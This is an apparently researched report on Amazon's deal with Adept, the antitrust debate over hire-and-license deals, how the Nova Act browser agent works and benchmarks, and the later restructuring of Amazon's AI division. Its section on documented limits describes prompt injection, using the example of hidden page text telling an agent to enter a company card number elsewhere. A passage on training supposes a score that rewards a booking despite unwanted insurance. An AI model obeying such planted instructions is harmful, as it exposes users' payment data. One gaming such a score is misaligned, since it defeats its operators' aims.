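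On February 4, a second U.S. Senate (2026) letter, this time from Warren, Blumenthal and Wyden, urged the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse any such deals that violated antitrust law. The senators listed Adept among the earlier examples but concentrated on newer and much larger deals, including Nvidia's with Groq. They also quoted 16 CFR 801.90 but replaced its references to the HSR Act with "[antitrust law]", which makes the rule sound broader than it is. The rule can create a duty to file, with fines for not filing, but it does not make a deal illegal. To block or reverse a deal, the government would have to show that the deal harmed competition.

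The government can bring such a case without a filing, and it can challenge deals of any size, including completed ones. With Adept, it would have had to explain how competition suffered when a startup with few customers, already looking for a buyer, lost its team. The senators' point about Anthropic is the most specific answer so far, but Adept had decided it could not afford to keep building such models. CCIA calls deals like this a "soft landing" that keeps specialists working when their startup cannot grow.

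On March 25, the FTC and the Justice Department issued a *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), which described a rise in unreported deals that had "the practical effect of eliminating a market participant". The agencies wrote that some of these deals combined licenses with hiring and left a startup legally intact "but not competitively viable". They asked whether the rules should change to cover such deals and certain non-exclusive licenses. The question suggests some doubt that the current rules cover them, though the agencies may only have wanted to make an existing duty explicit.

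CCIA replied that a broader rule would be unworkable because companies need an objective test they can apply before closing, and they cannot reliably predict whether a startup will remain viable or which employees are its "core". It also doubted that the HSR Act lets the agencies require such filings. CCIA pointed out that a January 2025 FTC staff report on AI partnerships had found no systemic problem with hire-and-license deals, while the senators quoted the same report as a warning about entrenched technology giants. The underlying study mainly covered investments such as Amazon's in Anthropic, so it is weak evidence for either side on a deal like Adept's.

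The FTC aimed to publish any proposed rule by the end of 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026), but none had appeared by early December. A new rule would probably not affect a deal that closed in 2024.

The Justice Department may test the existing rule first. On September 9, 2026, Méndez reported for Reuters, citing The New York Times, that the department was investigating whether Nvidia had tried to avoid scrutiny of its Groq deal. It had sent Nvidia a formal demand for information, a stronger step than the FTC's informal questions to Amazon. The department could fine Nvidia but would probably not seek to undo the deal. A penalty would be the first clear sign that 801.90 covers deals for a team and a non-exclusive license.

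### The British decision on Microsoft and Inflection

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has decided that a similar deal, between Microsoft and Inflection, was a merger. It opened a formal investigation in July 2024 and published its decision that September. Under British law, a merger can occur when two "enterprises" stop being distinct, and an enterprise can be just part of a business's activities. The CMA found that Inflection's team, its know-how and the license together counted as an enterprise, although Microsoft had not bought the company.

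The UK's Competition and Markets Authority cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Inflection's chatbot had few British users and had struggled to gain more.

The decision does not bind American officials, and the British definition of a merger is broader than the HSR Act's coverage of "voting securities or assets." But it weakens the claim that merger law can't apply to such deals because they are too different from acquisitions. It also suggests how a full review of the Adept deal might have ended, since Adept too had failed to build much of a business.

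### Whether the later departures weaken the case

By the end of February 2026, four of the five Adept co-founders Amazon had hired, including Luan, had left. Amazon's defenders see this as evidence that it never acquired Adept. A company that buys a factory or a patent keeps it until it chooses to sell, but Amazon had only employment contracts with the people it wanted most, and they were free to quit and start a competitor. On this view, Amazon temporarily won their services in an open labor market, a form of competition that antitrust law is supposed to encourage.

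The best reply is that people also leave after ordinary acquisitions. CCIA itself cited research on biotechnology that found inventors at acquired startups were 20% more likely to leave. Their leaving did not change the fact that the startups had been acquired. Officials also decide whether a deal required a filing by looking at what the buyer got when it closed. The co-founders' resignations did not change what Amazon got in June 2024, or restore Adept as an independent competitor.

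Their departures matter even less if one purpose of such a deal is to keep talent from rivals. FTC commissioner Mark Meador raised this possibility in a January 2026 speech, citing a report that companies may hire skilled people to "preempt rivals from accessing" them. Keeping people from rivals for even 20 months could be valuable in a fast-moving field. But there is no evidence that Amazon had this motive with Adept, and it put Luan's team to work on a product it released.

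The departures are therefore weak evidence about whether Amazon in effect acquired Adept. They are more relevant to how long any harm to competition lasted, because former Adept researchers who start or join other AI companies restore some of the competition lost when they went to Amazon.

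## How Nova Act works and how well it performs

Nova Act is the main public result of Amazon's deal with Adept. AWS sells it to companies that want to automate repetitive work on websites. Luan's lab designed it mainly for reliability, because an agent that usually succeeds is of little use if somebody has to watch it the whole time.

### From ACT-1 to Nova Act

Adept announced its first model, ACT-1, in September 2022. A user typed a request into a browser extension, and the model carried it out by clicking, typing and scrolling. ACT-1 never went on general sale. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a study of how to grade web agents, lists it as an early model of this kind, before Anthropic's computer-use feature in 2024 and OpenAI's Operator in 2025. This supports Luan's claim that Adept bet on agents early, but doesn't show that it was the first to do so.

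In October 2023 Adept released Fuyu-8B, a model that accepts images as well as text. Fuyu cut each image into patches and fed them directly into the language model, so it could take screenshots of different shapes and sizes. Many other models of this kind used a separate network to process images, often after shrinking them to a fixed size, which can blur small text and buttons.

Nova Act also reads the screen as a picture. Amazon had licensed Adept's models, but the version of Nova Act on sale since December 2025 runs on a customized Nova 2 Lite, one of Amazon's own smaller models. Amazon doesn't mention ACT-1 or Fuyu in Nova Act's launch posts or technical documentation. Luan said the lab had scaled up Adept's training methods, so the method and the people carried over, but it is unclear whether any of Adept's models or data did.

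### Booking a rental car, step by step

To book rental cars for a company's traveling employees, a developer could write a short Python program using Nova Act's software development kit (SDK). The program would open the rental company's website and give Nova Act a command in plain English, such as "search for a midsize car at Denver airport from Friday noon to Monday noon". A sample in Amazon's public code uses a similar command, "Find flights from Boston to Wolf on Feb 22nd".

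AWS's *Amazon Nova Act*, a "service card" that documents the product's design and limits, describes what happens next:

1. The SDK takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to AWS with the command.
2. The model writes out some reasoning about the page and chooses an action, such as clicking the box for the pickup location.
3. AWS checks the action against its safety rules and sends it back.
4. The SDK performs the action in the browser using Playwright, a common tool for controlling browsers.
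5. The SDK takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model determines that it has finished.

Researchers call this alternation of reasoning and action ReAct. The rental search might need half a dozen rounds: clicking the location box, typing "Denver", picking the airport from a list, choosing two dates on a calendar and pressing the search button.

The model can use each new screenshot to check its last action. If the calendar shows June when the trip is in July, the model can switch to July before it picks a date. But the same model both acts and checks whether the action worked, so a misread screenshot can make both the action and the check wrong.

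Because the commands sit inside an ordinary program, the developer can add a separate check. The program can use Nova Act to read the dates and total price on the page, then compare them with the employee's request and stop if they differ. If they match, it can give the next command, perhaps to choose the cheapest midsize car. That command could include an instruction Amazon suggested at the launch, "don't accept the insurance upsell". The program can also type a password through Playwright, without relying on the model.

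Nova Act hands a task to a person when the developer has asked for that or when it meets a problem it cannot resolve. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Act User Guide*, developers can use a ready-made handover service or build their own. Supervisors can be notified and step in through a dashboard. AWS recommends human approval for sensitive operations such as financial transactions, so a careful developer would have someone confirm the car and the price before the program pays.

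A handover is less reliable when it depends on the model detecting a problem than when the developer has scheduled it. AWS advises developers to specify what the agent should do in foreseeable cases. In its example, if a size is unavailable, the agent should choose the next size up and notify the user. For a car rental, the developer might allow a larger car up to a certain price and require a handover above it.

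### Why the toolkit splits a job into short steps

When it launched Nova Act in March 2025, Amazon wrote that agents given a high-level goal, such as "Book me a car in Denver for the weekend", "still require constant human hovering and supervision". It put the best models' success rate on such tasks in web browsers at 30% to 60%. The Nova Act SDK therefore encourages developers to divide a job into small commands, such as "search" and "check out", and test each one.

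The reason is that errors accumulate over a long job. If an agent cannot recover from a mistake, and each of *n* independent steps succeeds with probability *p*, then:

chance of finishing = *p*ⁿ

To finish 90% of 20-step jobs, an agent would need about 99.5% per step.

Splitting the job doesn't reduce the number of clicks, but it lets the program catch a mistake before the next command builds on it. Suppose a developer divides the 20 steps into four commands of five steps each. After each command, the program checks the result and, if it is wrong, resets the page and tries that command once more. If the check is perfect and the second attempt is independent of the first, the results improve greatly:

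| Success per step | 20 steps with no checks | Four checked commands, one retry each |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 81% |
| 99% | 82% | 99% |

These figures are idealized, because real checks miss errors and some actions cannot be undone. If the agent pays for the car and the confirmation page fails to load, a retry could book a second car.

The steps may not be independent either, because failures often cluster on particular websites. An agent that works perfectly on 95 websites out of 100 and fails at everything on the other five would average 95% success per step, but it would also complete 95% of its jobs, far more than the 36% the formula gives. Retrying would not help on the five bad sites, because the agent would fail again for the same reason.

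An agent can recover from some mistakes, such as opening the wrong menu, and in those cases the formula underestimates the agent's chance of finishing. But a mistake can also leave the agent on an unfamiliar page, where it is more likely to make another. A developer who tests the agent only on ordinary pages may never see this, and may overestimate its ability to recover.

Short commands also have a drawback, because the developer has to work out a route through the website in advance. AWS acknowledges that a broader command may keep working after a site changes its layout, but says it is more ambiguous and so may be less reliable. Luan called agents the last missing piece on the way to general intelligence, and the launch post described a dream of agents that could organize a wedding. Amazon released a more modest product, a tool for developers who already knew what each stage of the job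 should be.

### How Amazon trained it

Amazon started with a large model that handles text and images, then fine-tuned it on examples prepared by human specialists. In this process, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to produce the reasoning or action in each example.

Copying people works less well when something goes wrong. People who demonstrate a booking mostly click the right buttons, so their examples rarely show how to recover from a wrong click. At the launch, Amazon argued that agents for complex tasks needed reinforcement learning in many different environments as well as "simple demonstrations". It described the first Nova Act model as an early result of a much larger training plan.

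By Nova Act's general release in December 2025, Amazon's explanation of the model centered on reinforcement learning. The model practiced by trial and error in what Amazon's *Building AI agents that actually work* calls "RL gyms", which are simulated versions of travel sites, project management tools and customer record systems. Amazon compared the process to a chess program that improves by playing itself. AWS said the aim was to get the model to explore and "to recover from an unexpected trajectory".

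A simulation suits this kind of practice. On a real rental site, thousands of trial bookings would tie up cars and cost money, and prices would change between attempts. A simulated site can start every attempt from the same state, and its records can show whether the right reservation exists at the end.

Amazon has described the gyms but not how they score an attempt. AWS lists three criteria for judging a workflow in use: Nova Act completed it as specified, made no errors that a person had to fix, and kept to standards of safety, fairness and reliability. These criteria are for customers, and Amazon may have used others in training. If the training score depended only on whether a reservation existed, an agent could get full marks even after adding unwanted insurance.

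Amazon also says it trained the model, the SDK, the orchestrator (the software that coordinates the steps) and the browser controls "as a single unified system". Browser controls are ordinary software and don't learn as a neural network does, so Amazon probably means that the model practiced with the same tools it would later use for customers. That could help it handle small problems that a separately trained model might not have encountered, such as a menu that opens more slowly than expected.

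The launch posts and the service card leave out the model's size, the number of gyms and tasks, the amount of human-prepared data and the computing power used. They also don't compare the finished model with a version trained only on examples. Amazon's explanation of why Nova Act is reliable is plausible, but without this information outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

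### The launch scores

When Amazon unveiled Nova Act in March 2025, it published the agent's results on three tests alongside those of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's computer-using agent (CUA), the model behind Operator. Amazon ran all the tests itself.

| Test | Nova Act | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot Web Text | 93.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| ScreenSpot Web Icon | 87.9% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
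| GroundUI Web | 80.5% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

Amazon claimed "best-in-class performance on benchmarks like ScreenSpot and GroundUI Web", but Nova Act came last of the three models on GroundUI, as VentureBeat pointed out. It led the other two tests by a small margin. Amazon noted that it had used simple prompts and that better ones might be possible for the rival models.

All three tests measure whether a model can find the right thing on a screen. In a typical question, the model is given a page and must click a particular button or piece of text. It does not have to plan a series of actions, notice that one has failed or decide when the job is complete. A high score therefore shows that a model can locate items on a screen, which an agent needs to do, but not that it can complete a whole task such as booking a car.

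At 93.9% per step, an agent would finish a 20-step job only about 28% of the time. But the test scores can't simply be applied to a job like a rental booking, which uses a few familiar kinds of pages and elements, while the test includes many. Amazon had also tested parts of websites where agents often fail, such as date pickers, drop-down menus and pop-ups, and said it had aimed for more than 90% on those. It did not publish the tests or the individual results.

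Amazon also reported that early versions of the model coped with web games without any training on video games. VentureBeat described a demonstration in which Rick Liu, a member of the team, had the agent play a game about a pigeon. This suggests that the model could apply what it had learned to unfamiliar screens, but Amazon chose the example and gave no success rate.

### The general release and its customers

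After the research preview, AWS opened a limited preview for selected customers who wanted to use Nova Act in their businesses. Amazon's *Useful, reliable agents from prototype to production* reported progress on longer forms and on recovering from mistakes. AWS made the service generally available on December 2, 2025, at first only from its data centers in Northern Virginia.

Developers could now try commands on a web page without writing code, refine them in a programming tool and send the finished agent to AWS to run. They could also review the model's reasoning, actions and screenshots afterward, which makes it easier to find the step where a job went wrong. AWS's *Build reliable AI agents for UI workflow automation with Amazon Nova Act* announced these features and referred customers to a separate page for pricing.

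The same post claimed "over 90% task reliability at scale". Amazon's own announcement made a slightly weaker claim, that customers were achieving 90% on workflows such as updating a customer record. Neither named the customers or said how many tasks the figure covered. AWS tells customers to measure reliability on their own tasks because websites and definitions of success vary, so a buyer can't count on 90% for a new task.

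Even if the figure is right, whether it is good enough depends on the job. Amazon had shown an agent that ordered a salad every Tuesday with nobody watching. At 90% reliability, the order would be missing or wrong about five times a year. For a company that runs a task 100,000 times a month, 90% would mean 10,000 failures a month. AWS usually reports test scores as an average of five runs, which can hide how unreliable an agent is when it repeats a task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent run would get all five right only about 59% of the time.

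Amazon named four main customers in its announcement. Their comments come from a marketing post, so they are better evidence of what the companies used Nova Act for than of how well it worked.

Hertz used Nova Act to test its website. The agent created, changed and canceled reservations to check that the site still worked after programmers had modified it. Mu Qiao, a senior director of software engineering at Hertz, said that work that had taken weeks now took hours and that the company was shipping software five times faster.

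Amazon Leo, Amazon's satellite internet business, also used Nova Act for testing. The agent works through a test once, and ordinary software then repeats the recorded actions three times faster and without any AI cost. Replaying the actions also limits how often the result depends on the model's choices. If the page changes, the system adapts.

1Password used Nova Act to log in to websites, and Amazon said that a single prompt worked across hundreds of them. Sola Systems, a startup that automates office work for other companies, said it used the service for processes "where errors aren't acceptable" that run hundreds of thousands of times a month. Sola gave no error rate, but if that description is accurate, its agents must either succeed far more than 90% of the time or have other software and people to catch their failures.

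Hertz and Amazon Leo both use Nova Act for testing, which is a forgiving job for an agent. If it wrongly reports a fault, an engineer wastes some time, but no customer loses a reservation. The early customers show that companies found uses for the product, but not that many were willing to let it spend money or change important records unsupervised. Amazon's Alexa+ assistant was closer to that kind of use. At the March launch, Amazon said Alexa+ was already using Nova Act to complete tasks on websites without a suitable API.

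### Documented limits

AWS limits each task to 100 steps and each browser session to 30 minutes. Nova Act works best with English commands, and customers cannot train the model on their own data. It has no built-in information about a company's internal systems, so it may make mistakes with an unusual menu in a private program. The same command can also lead to different actions on different days, for example if a slow connection delays a pop-up.

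The most serious documented weakness is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page. While booking a car, for example, an agent might encounter a line of text telling it to visit another site and enter the company's card number. A person would ignore that line, but the agent reads it in the same screenshot as the rest of the page and may obey it. AWS trained Nova Act to resist such attacks but wrote that it "cannot guarantee" that the agent will deflect them all. AWS advises developers to restrict the agent to approved websites and give it only the tools it needs. The SDK blocks file uploads by default.

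AWS also reported that Nova Act blocked 96.4% of harmful requests in an internal test that included fraud and weapons. Those requests came openly from the user, so the result gives little indication of how often the agent would follow instructions hidden on a web page.

### Whether Nova Act led REAL Bench

Luan said in his farewell post that Nova Act topped REAL Bench, a public test that requires agents to complete whole tasks. If that is correct, it would be much stronger evidence than the launch scores.

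*REAL*, a paper by Garg, Caples and colleagues first released in April 2025, describes the test. AGI Inc, a startup separate from Amazon's AGI Lab, led the work. The researchers built copies of 11 popular websites, including Amazon, Airbnb, Gmail and Uber, and wrote 112 tasks for them. In one task, the agent must rebook the last place the user stayed in London and message the landlord. The copies keep prices, dates and other data fixed, so every agent faces the same conditions.

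When a task requires a change, such as a booking, a program compares the site's stored data before and after. The agent passes only if every required change matches exactly. When a task asks for information, a language model grades the answer against a set of criteria. Some tasks require both, and a few are impossible, which tests whether the agent reports that it could not do them.

People given three minutes per task completed 96.4% of the tasks. With the researchers' basic agent software, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, completed 41.1%. Anthropic's own computer-use software completed 42.9%.

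OpenAI's CUA completed only 7.1% of the tasks, though it had found the right item on the screen 81% to 88% of the time in Amazon's launch tests. The way the researchers connected it to the test may have lowered its completion score, but the gap still illustrates how poorly the launch tests predict whether an agent can finish a job.

Garg and colleagues also looked at why agents failed. On the copy of Amazon's store, an agent that needed two items put one in the cart, clicked the wrong button for the second, and checked out as though it had both. On the copy of Uber, agents opened a menu for scheduling a later ride and could not find their way back. Amazon tried to reduce such failures with short commands and training on recovery.

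Luan gave neither a score nor a date, but Amazon had made a similar claim two months earlier. In its December 2025 announcement, Amazon wrote that Nova Act performed better than other models on both versions of REAL Bench and on WorkArena L1, a test of office tasks. Amazon put the scores in a chart rather than in the text and linked to its methods. Amazon probably ran REAL Bench itself, since entrants run their own agents and submit the results, according to AGI Inc's *AGI SDK*. The toolkit also includes an example script for Nova Act.

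The clearest independent record appears to contradict Luan. Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL*, a collection of results for individual tasks, gives "nova-act-v1.0" a success rate of 63.5%. That puts it eighth, behind several Claude and Gemini models and Grok 4 Fast:

| Rank in the Stanford record | Agent or model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.7% |
| 2 | Anthropic computer use | 72.7% |
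| 3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 71.8% |
| 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8% |
| 8 | Nova Act v1.0 | 63.5% |
| 9 | GPT-5 | 61.8% |

Every named model above Nova Act came out before Amazon's December announcement, so newer competitors do not explain the difference. But the record is a poor ranking because many agents did not attempt all of its 233 tasks, which probably come from both versions of the test. An agent that attempted mostly easy tasks would look better than one that attempted everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has four entries. The three with extended reasoning scored 71.8%, 41.1% (the figure from the original paper) and 35.1% (with software called Browser Use). The one without extended reasoning scored 33.9%. The choice of tasks or software can apparently change the same model's score by more than 30 points. The Stanford page also gives no date for Nova Act's run.

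Luan's claim is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. Nova Act may have led the public leaderboard when he wrote or in the weeks before, and Amazon published a comparison that supports his claim. However, no dated copy of the leaderboard showing Nova Act in first place has been found, nor has a reliable ranking from late 2026.

First place on REAL Bench would also have been limited evidence of how well Nova Act works on real websites. The benchmark's copies of websites have no logins or tests for telling people from robots, and their contents never change. AGI Inc still argued in its introduction to the benchmark that an agent able to do tasks on the copies should manage them on the real websites too. Amazon trained Nova Act on simulated websites, including travel sites, so the test was close to the conditions in which it had practiced. That isn't cheating, and there is no evidence that Amazon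 trained on the benchmark's own tasks.

The grading is also imperfect. *AgentRewardBench* found that fixed rules like REAL's data check tend to undercount successes, because an agent may complete a task in a way the rules don't cover. *WAREX* (2025), a study of web agents' reliability, used a language model to grade all 112 tasks because its researchers considered that more accurate. A gap of a few points between two agents may therefore come from the grading.

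### How the leading models compare in late 2026

Agents from other companies have improved quickly since Luan's claim. Results from different tests can't be combined into a single ranking, but they suggest that completing ordinary tasks on a website no longer distinguishes a product from its competitors.

WebVoyager, for example, has 643 tasks on 15 real websites. *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, kept by Steel.dev, which sells tools for browser agents, ranks an agent using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first, with 99.2%, or about five failures. AGI Inc's *What is REAL Bench?* reports that the company's own agent completed 99.8% of 1,000 shopping tasks on a copy of a store from REAL Bench. AGI Inc built both the agent and the test, so its result needs more caution than the WebVoyager score.

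Other tests cover whole computers, including desktop programs. On OSWorld-Verified, Fable 5 scored 85.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 83.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 78.7%, according to a June comparison by R&D World (2026). Researchers have since introduced a harder version, OSWorld 2.0. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*) and promoted its ability to use a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on an offline portion of OSWorld 2.0, compared with 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Both scores include credit for partly finished tasks, so the share of tasks that either model completed could be lower.

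GPT-6 Astra also scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses crowded screens from professional software and is harder than the related test Amazon used in 2025. Nova Act scored 93.9% on that easier test.

There is no known result for Nova Act on OSWorld 2.0 or ScreenSpot-Pro, so exactly how far it is from the leaders is unknown. The length of OSWorld 2.0 tasks gives some idea of how the field has changed. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, longer than AWS allows for a whole Nova Act browser session.

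High scores have not settled how reliable agents are. On Online-Mind2Web, a test using 136 live websites, human graders gave an older Claude model 61.0% and an automatic grader gave it 47.7%, according to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*. A research group at Princeton has paused its own *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard while it works on measuring agents' reliability. A company that wants to automate car rentals still needs to know how often an agent will book the wrong car, and it can't learn that from a score on other tasks.

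A specialized product can still be the better choice if it is cheaper or faster, and Nova Act includes tools for checking steps and handing them to people. Nova 2 Lite is a small model, which should help with cost and speed, though no published test compares the cost of Nova Act and its newer rivals on the same job. But OpenAI now promotes GPT-6 Astra for filling in online forms, updating customer records and testing websites, which are among the main jobs Amazon designed Nova Act to do. OpenAI also offers the model through Bedrock, the AWS service for using AI models from different companies, so the two compete within Amazon's own cloud.

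## Amazon's AI organization before and after Luan left

Nova Act came from a small part of a large division, which Amazon reorganized both before and after Luan left. In December 2025, two months before he resigned, the company put new people in charge of its AI models. In July 2026, five months after he left, it cut jobs, closed his lab's San Francisco site and largely stopped developing most of its flagship Nova models to concentrate on a new one.

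### The AGI organization under Rohit Prasad

Amazon formed the AGI organization in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, and put Rohit Prasad in charge. Prasad had been the head scientist for the Alexa voice assistant. According to Fortune, Amazon wanted a large language model good enough to revive Alexa, and almost all of the new group's leaders came from the Alexa business.

The work went badly at first. In June 2024, the month Amazon hired Adept's team, Fortune cited more than a dozen people who had worked on Alexa in reporting that Amazon had missed its chance to dominate AI with the assistant. They blamed a lack of suitable data, among other things. Prasad kept telling staff to "get some magic" out of the model. Fortune's sources may have been unusually unhappy with the project, but documents leaked some months later also described critical flaws in the delayed new Alexa. Luan and his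 colleagues therefore joined a division already under pressure.

Amazon introduced its first Nova models in December 2024, the same month it founded the AGI Lab under Luan. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* later described the lab's purpose both as chasing "human-level AI" and as making agents more useful to businesses, which Luan saw as one project.

Amazon hired only 40 to 50 people from Adept, so if the lab had about 80 people at its peak, as The Information reported, at least 30 must have come from elsewhere. That fits Amazon's original plan to add "a few dozen" researchers. GeekWire reported that more than a dozen of the Adept hires had left by July 2026.

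### The reorganization of December 2025

In early December 2025, Amazon launched four Nova 2 models at re:Invent, the annual AWS conference. It also launched Nova Forge, a service that lets companies mix their own data into a Nova model early in its training, and made Nova Act generally available. Amazon (2025) called the new models "frontier" models and claimed they had "industry-leading price-performance".

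On December 17, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told employees that Prasad would leave at the end of the year. Fortune called the news somewhat surprising because Prasad had just discussed the new models at the conference.

Jassy gave responsibility for the models to Peter DeSantis, who had overseen the teams that design AWS's global infrastructure. DeSantis would run a new organization that combined AI models with custom chips and quantum computing, and would report directly to Jassy. In his memo, Jassy cited "the advantages of optimizing across models, chips, and cloud software and infrastructure" as the reason for combining them.

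Those advantages are mainly speed and cost. A chip handles some number formats and sizes of calculation faster than others, so a model designed for a particular chip can do the same work with less hardware and electricity. Chip designers benefit too, because a new chip takes years to develop and model builders can tell them which calculations future models will need. Amazon sells access to its Trainium chips as an alternative to Nvidia's, so a good model that ran well on Trainium would help sell both the model and the chips. The case for adding quantum computing is harder to see, since today's language models don't run on quantum computers.

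Jassy also put Pieter Abbeel in charge of research on frontier models, Amazon's most advanced, citing his expertise in generative AI and reinforcement learning. Abbeel had announced the lab with Luan a year earlier. Luan remained head of the lab, but Fortune's account of the memo does not mention him or the lab.

In the passages Fortune quoted, Jassy explained why he had chosen DeSantis but not why Prasad was leaving. Fortune connected the departure with two years of reports that Amazon's work on Alexa and AGI had fallen behind. It also cited an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, who had said in October that AWS was in "last place" in the AI cloud race. Prasad did not run AWS, so that remark is weak evidence about his models. The reports about Alexa are more relevant, but they don't show whether Jassy pushed Prasad out or Prasad chose to go.

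Jassy announced the reorganization under DeSantis ten weeks before Luan announced his departure, and Luan spent his last two months at Amazon under the new leadership. Some later coverage gets this order wrong. The Next Web wrote that Prasad and Luan left and that Amazon "then" moved its AGI work under DeSantis, which makes the reorganization look like a response to losing both of them.

### The job cuts and site closure of July 2026

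By June 2026 DeSantis was openly acknowledging that Amazon was behind, telling CNBC that its models "haven't been at the very frontier for the very largest, most demanding workloads", according to eWeek. Amazon had used the word "frontier" for its Nova 2 models only six months earlier. DeSantis said the company aimed to build one of the "most capable intelligent models out there". Stan (2026) reported in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* that he hoped to close the gap in a year, relying on Amazon's chips and proprietary data.

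On Wednesday, July 22, Amazon cut jobs in the AGI organization. Reuters found online posts from affected employees in two groups, AGI data services under Adeeb Shanaa and AGI information under Vishal Sharma. eWeek reported that the cuts also affected people who worked on customizing models and on post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and complete tasks. So the cuts went well beyond Luan's old lab. Amazon did not say how many jobs it had cut.

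Amazon offered the affected US employees 90 days of pay and benefits, help finding work, temporary health coverage and, for those who qualified, severance. It had cut 16,000 jobs across the company in January and made smaller cuts since. The July layoffs were therefore part of a wider effort to reduce staff, and Amazon's opinion of its AI models may explain only some of them.

The Information then reported that Amazon had closed the AGI Lab. A spokesperson confirmed to GeekWire that Amazon was closing the San Francisco AGI site and said that frontier model research would continue under Abbeel. Amazon did not confirm that the lab itself had closed, but the group probably did not survive as a unit, since Amazon told affected employees that they could look for other roles at the company and GeekWire's report mentions no new home or leader for the lab.

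It is also unclear how many people lost their jobs when the site closed. In *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure*, published in the online magazine Futurism, Wilkins (2026) called it "an 80-person site", but 80 was the lab's peak size. The lab was probably smaller by July because many of the Adept hires had already left, and some of the remaining staff may have found other jobs at Amazon.

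Amazon said that Nova Act remained available on AWS and that customers were still using it. Amazon closed the office of its best-known agent researchers while it was expanding its other services for agents and AWS was spending $1 billion to place its engineers inside businesses that were building agents. GeekWire saw this as part of a wider industry shift toward helping customers use existing models.

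### The end of most of the Nova line

On July 28, Business Insider reported that Amazon was winding down most of its flagship Nova models, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Business Insider that Amazon had put four models into "keep the lights on" mode, a software engineering term for keeping a product running for existing customers while spending as little as possible on improving it.

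The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn listed the products that Amazon would go on supporting, in an article by 李, in *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型*. Together, the reports give this picture:

| Product | Purpose | Reported status in late July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | High-end general model | Minimal upkeep |
| Nova 2 Omni | Handles several kinds of media | Minimal upkeep |
| Nova Reel | Generates video | Minimal upkeep |
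| Nova Canvas | Generates images | Minimal upkeep |
| Nova 2 Lite | Smaller, cheaper general model | Support continues |
| Nova 2 Sonic | Speech | Support continues |
| Nova Forge | Lets customers build their own versions of Nova | Support continues |
| Nova Act | Browser agent | Support continues |

Omni had the shortest run. Amazon launched it in December 2025 as one of the conference's main announcements and stopped prioritizing it less than eight months later. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) reported that several of the models were approaching end-of-life deadlines, so some customers would have to switch after a period of minimal upkeep.

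Amazon's decision to keep both Nova Act and Nova 2 Lite mattered to Nova Act's customers because Nova Act depends on Nova 2 Lite. But continued support does not mean that Amazon is still training better versions of the agent, and several employees said there was considerable uncertainty inside the company about the direction of the Nova products.

A spokesperson said Amazon changes its range of models as customers' needs change and helps customers move to new ones, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Phases Out Some AI Models, Advances Others* (2026). All AI companies retire old models, usually because they have better ones to replace them, but in July Amazon did not yet have a replacement for Premier or Omni.

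Business Insider's sources said that Amazon was moving engineers and computing power to Abbeel's group, Frontier Model Research, which was working on a new flagship model due at the next re:Invent. The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* concluded that Amazon was not leaving the AI race.

### Ergo, the model that followed

Abbeel's group released the new model, Amazon Ergo, on schedule on December 1, 2026. It is designed for programming and for office work that takes many steps. Reuters' *Amazon Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model, Faster Chip* (2026) reported the launch alongside that of a new chip system. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Amazon released it with open weights, so anyone can download those numbers, run the model on their own computers and train it further. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading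 models private.

Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo on twelve tests. The table compares Ergo on seven of them with three current closed models and the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. AI SWE and Ultra Long Horizon are Amazon's own tests.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
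| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| AI SWE | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 58.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 69.9 | 62.3 | 65.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 |

Amazon described Ergo as "in the mix with the frontier". That description is fair for DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA, where Ergo beat both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Amazon ranked Ergo second in its charts for those tests, but left out Fable 5.2, which beat Ergo on both. But on eight of the twelve tests, Ergo scored below all three closed models, often by a wide margin. Fable 5.2 completed more than three times as many tasks as Ergo on Ultra Long Horizon.

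Ergo did better against older closed models, beating both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on eleven of the twelve tests. Those two were among the leading models in June, when DeSantis said he hoped to catch up within a year. Amazon had passed them by December, but by then OpenAI and Anthropic had released better ones.

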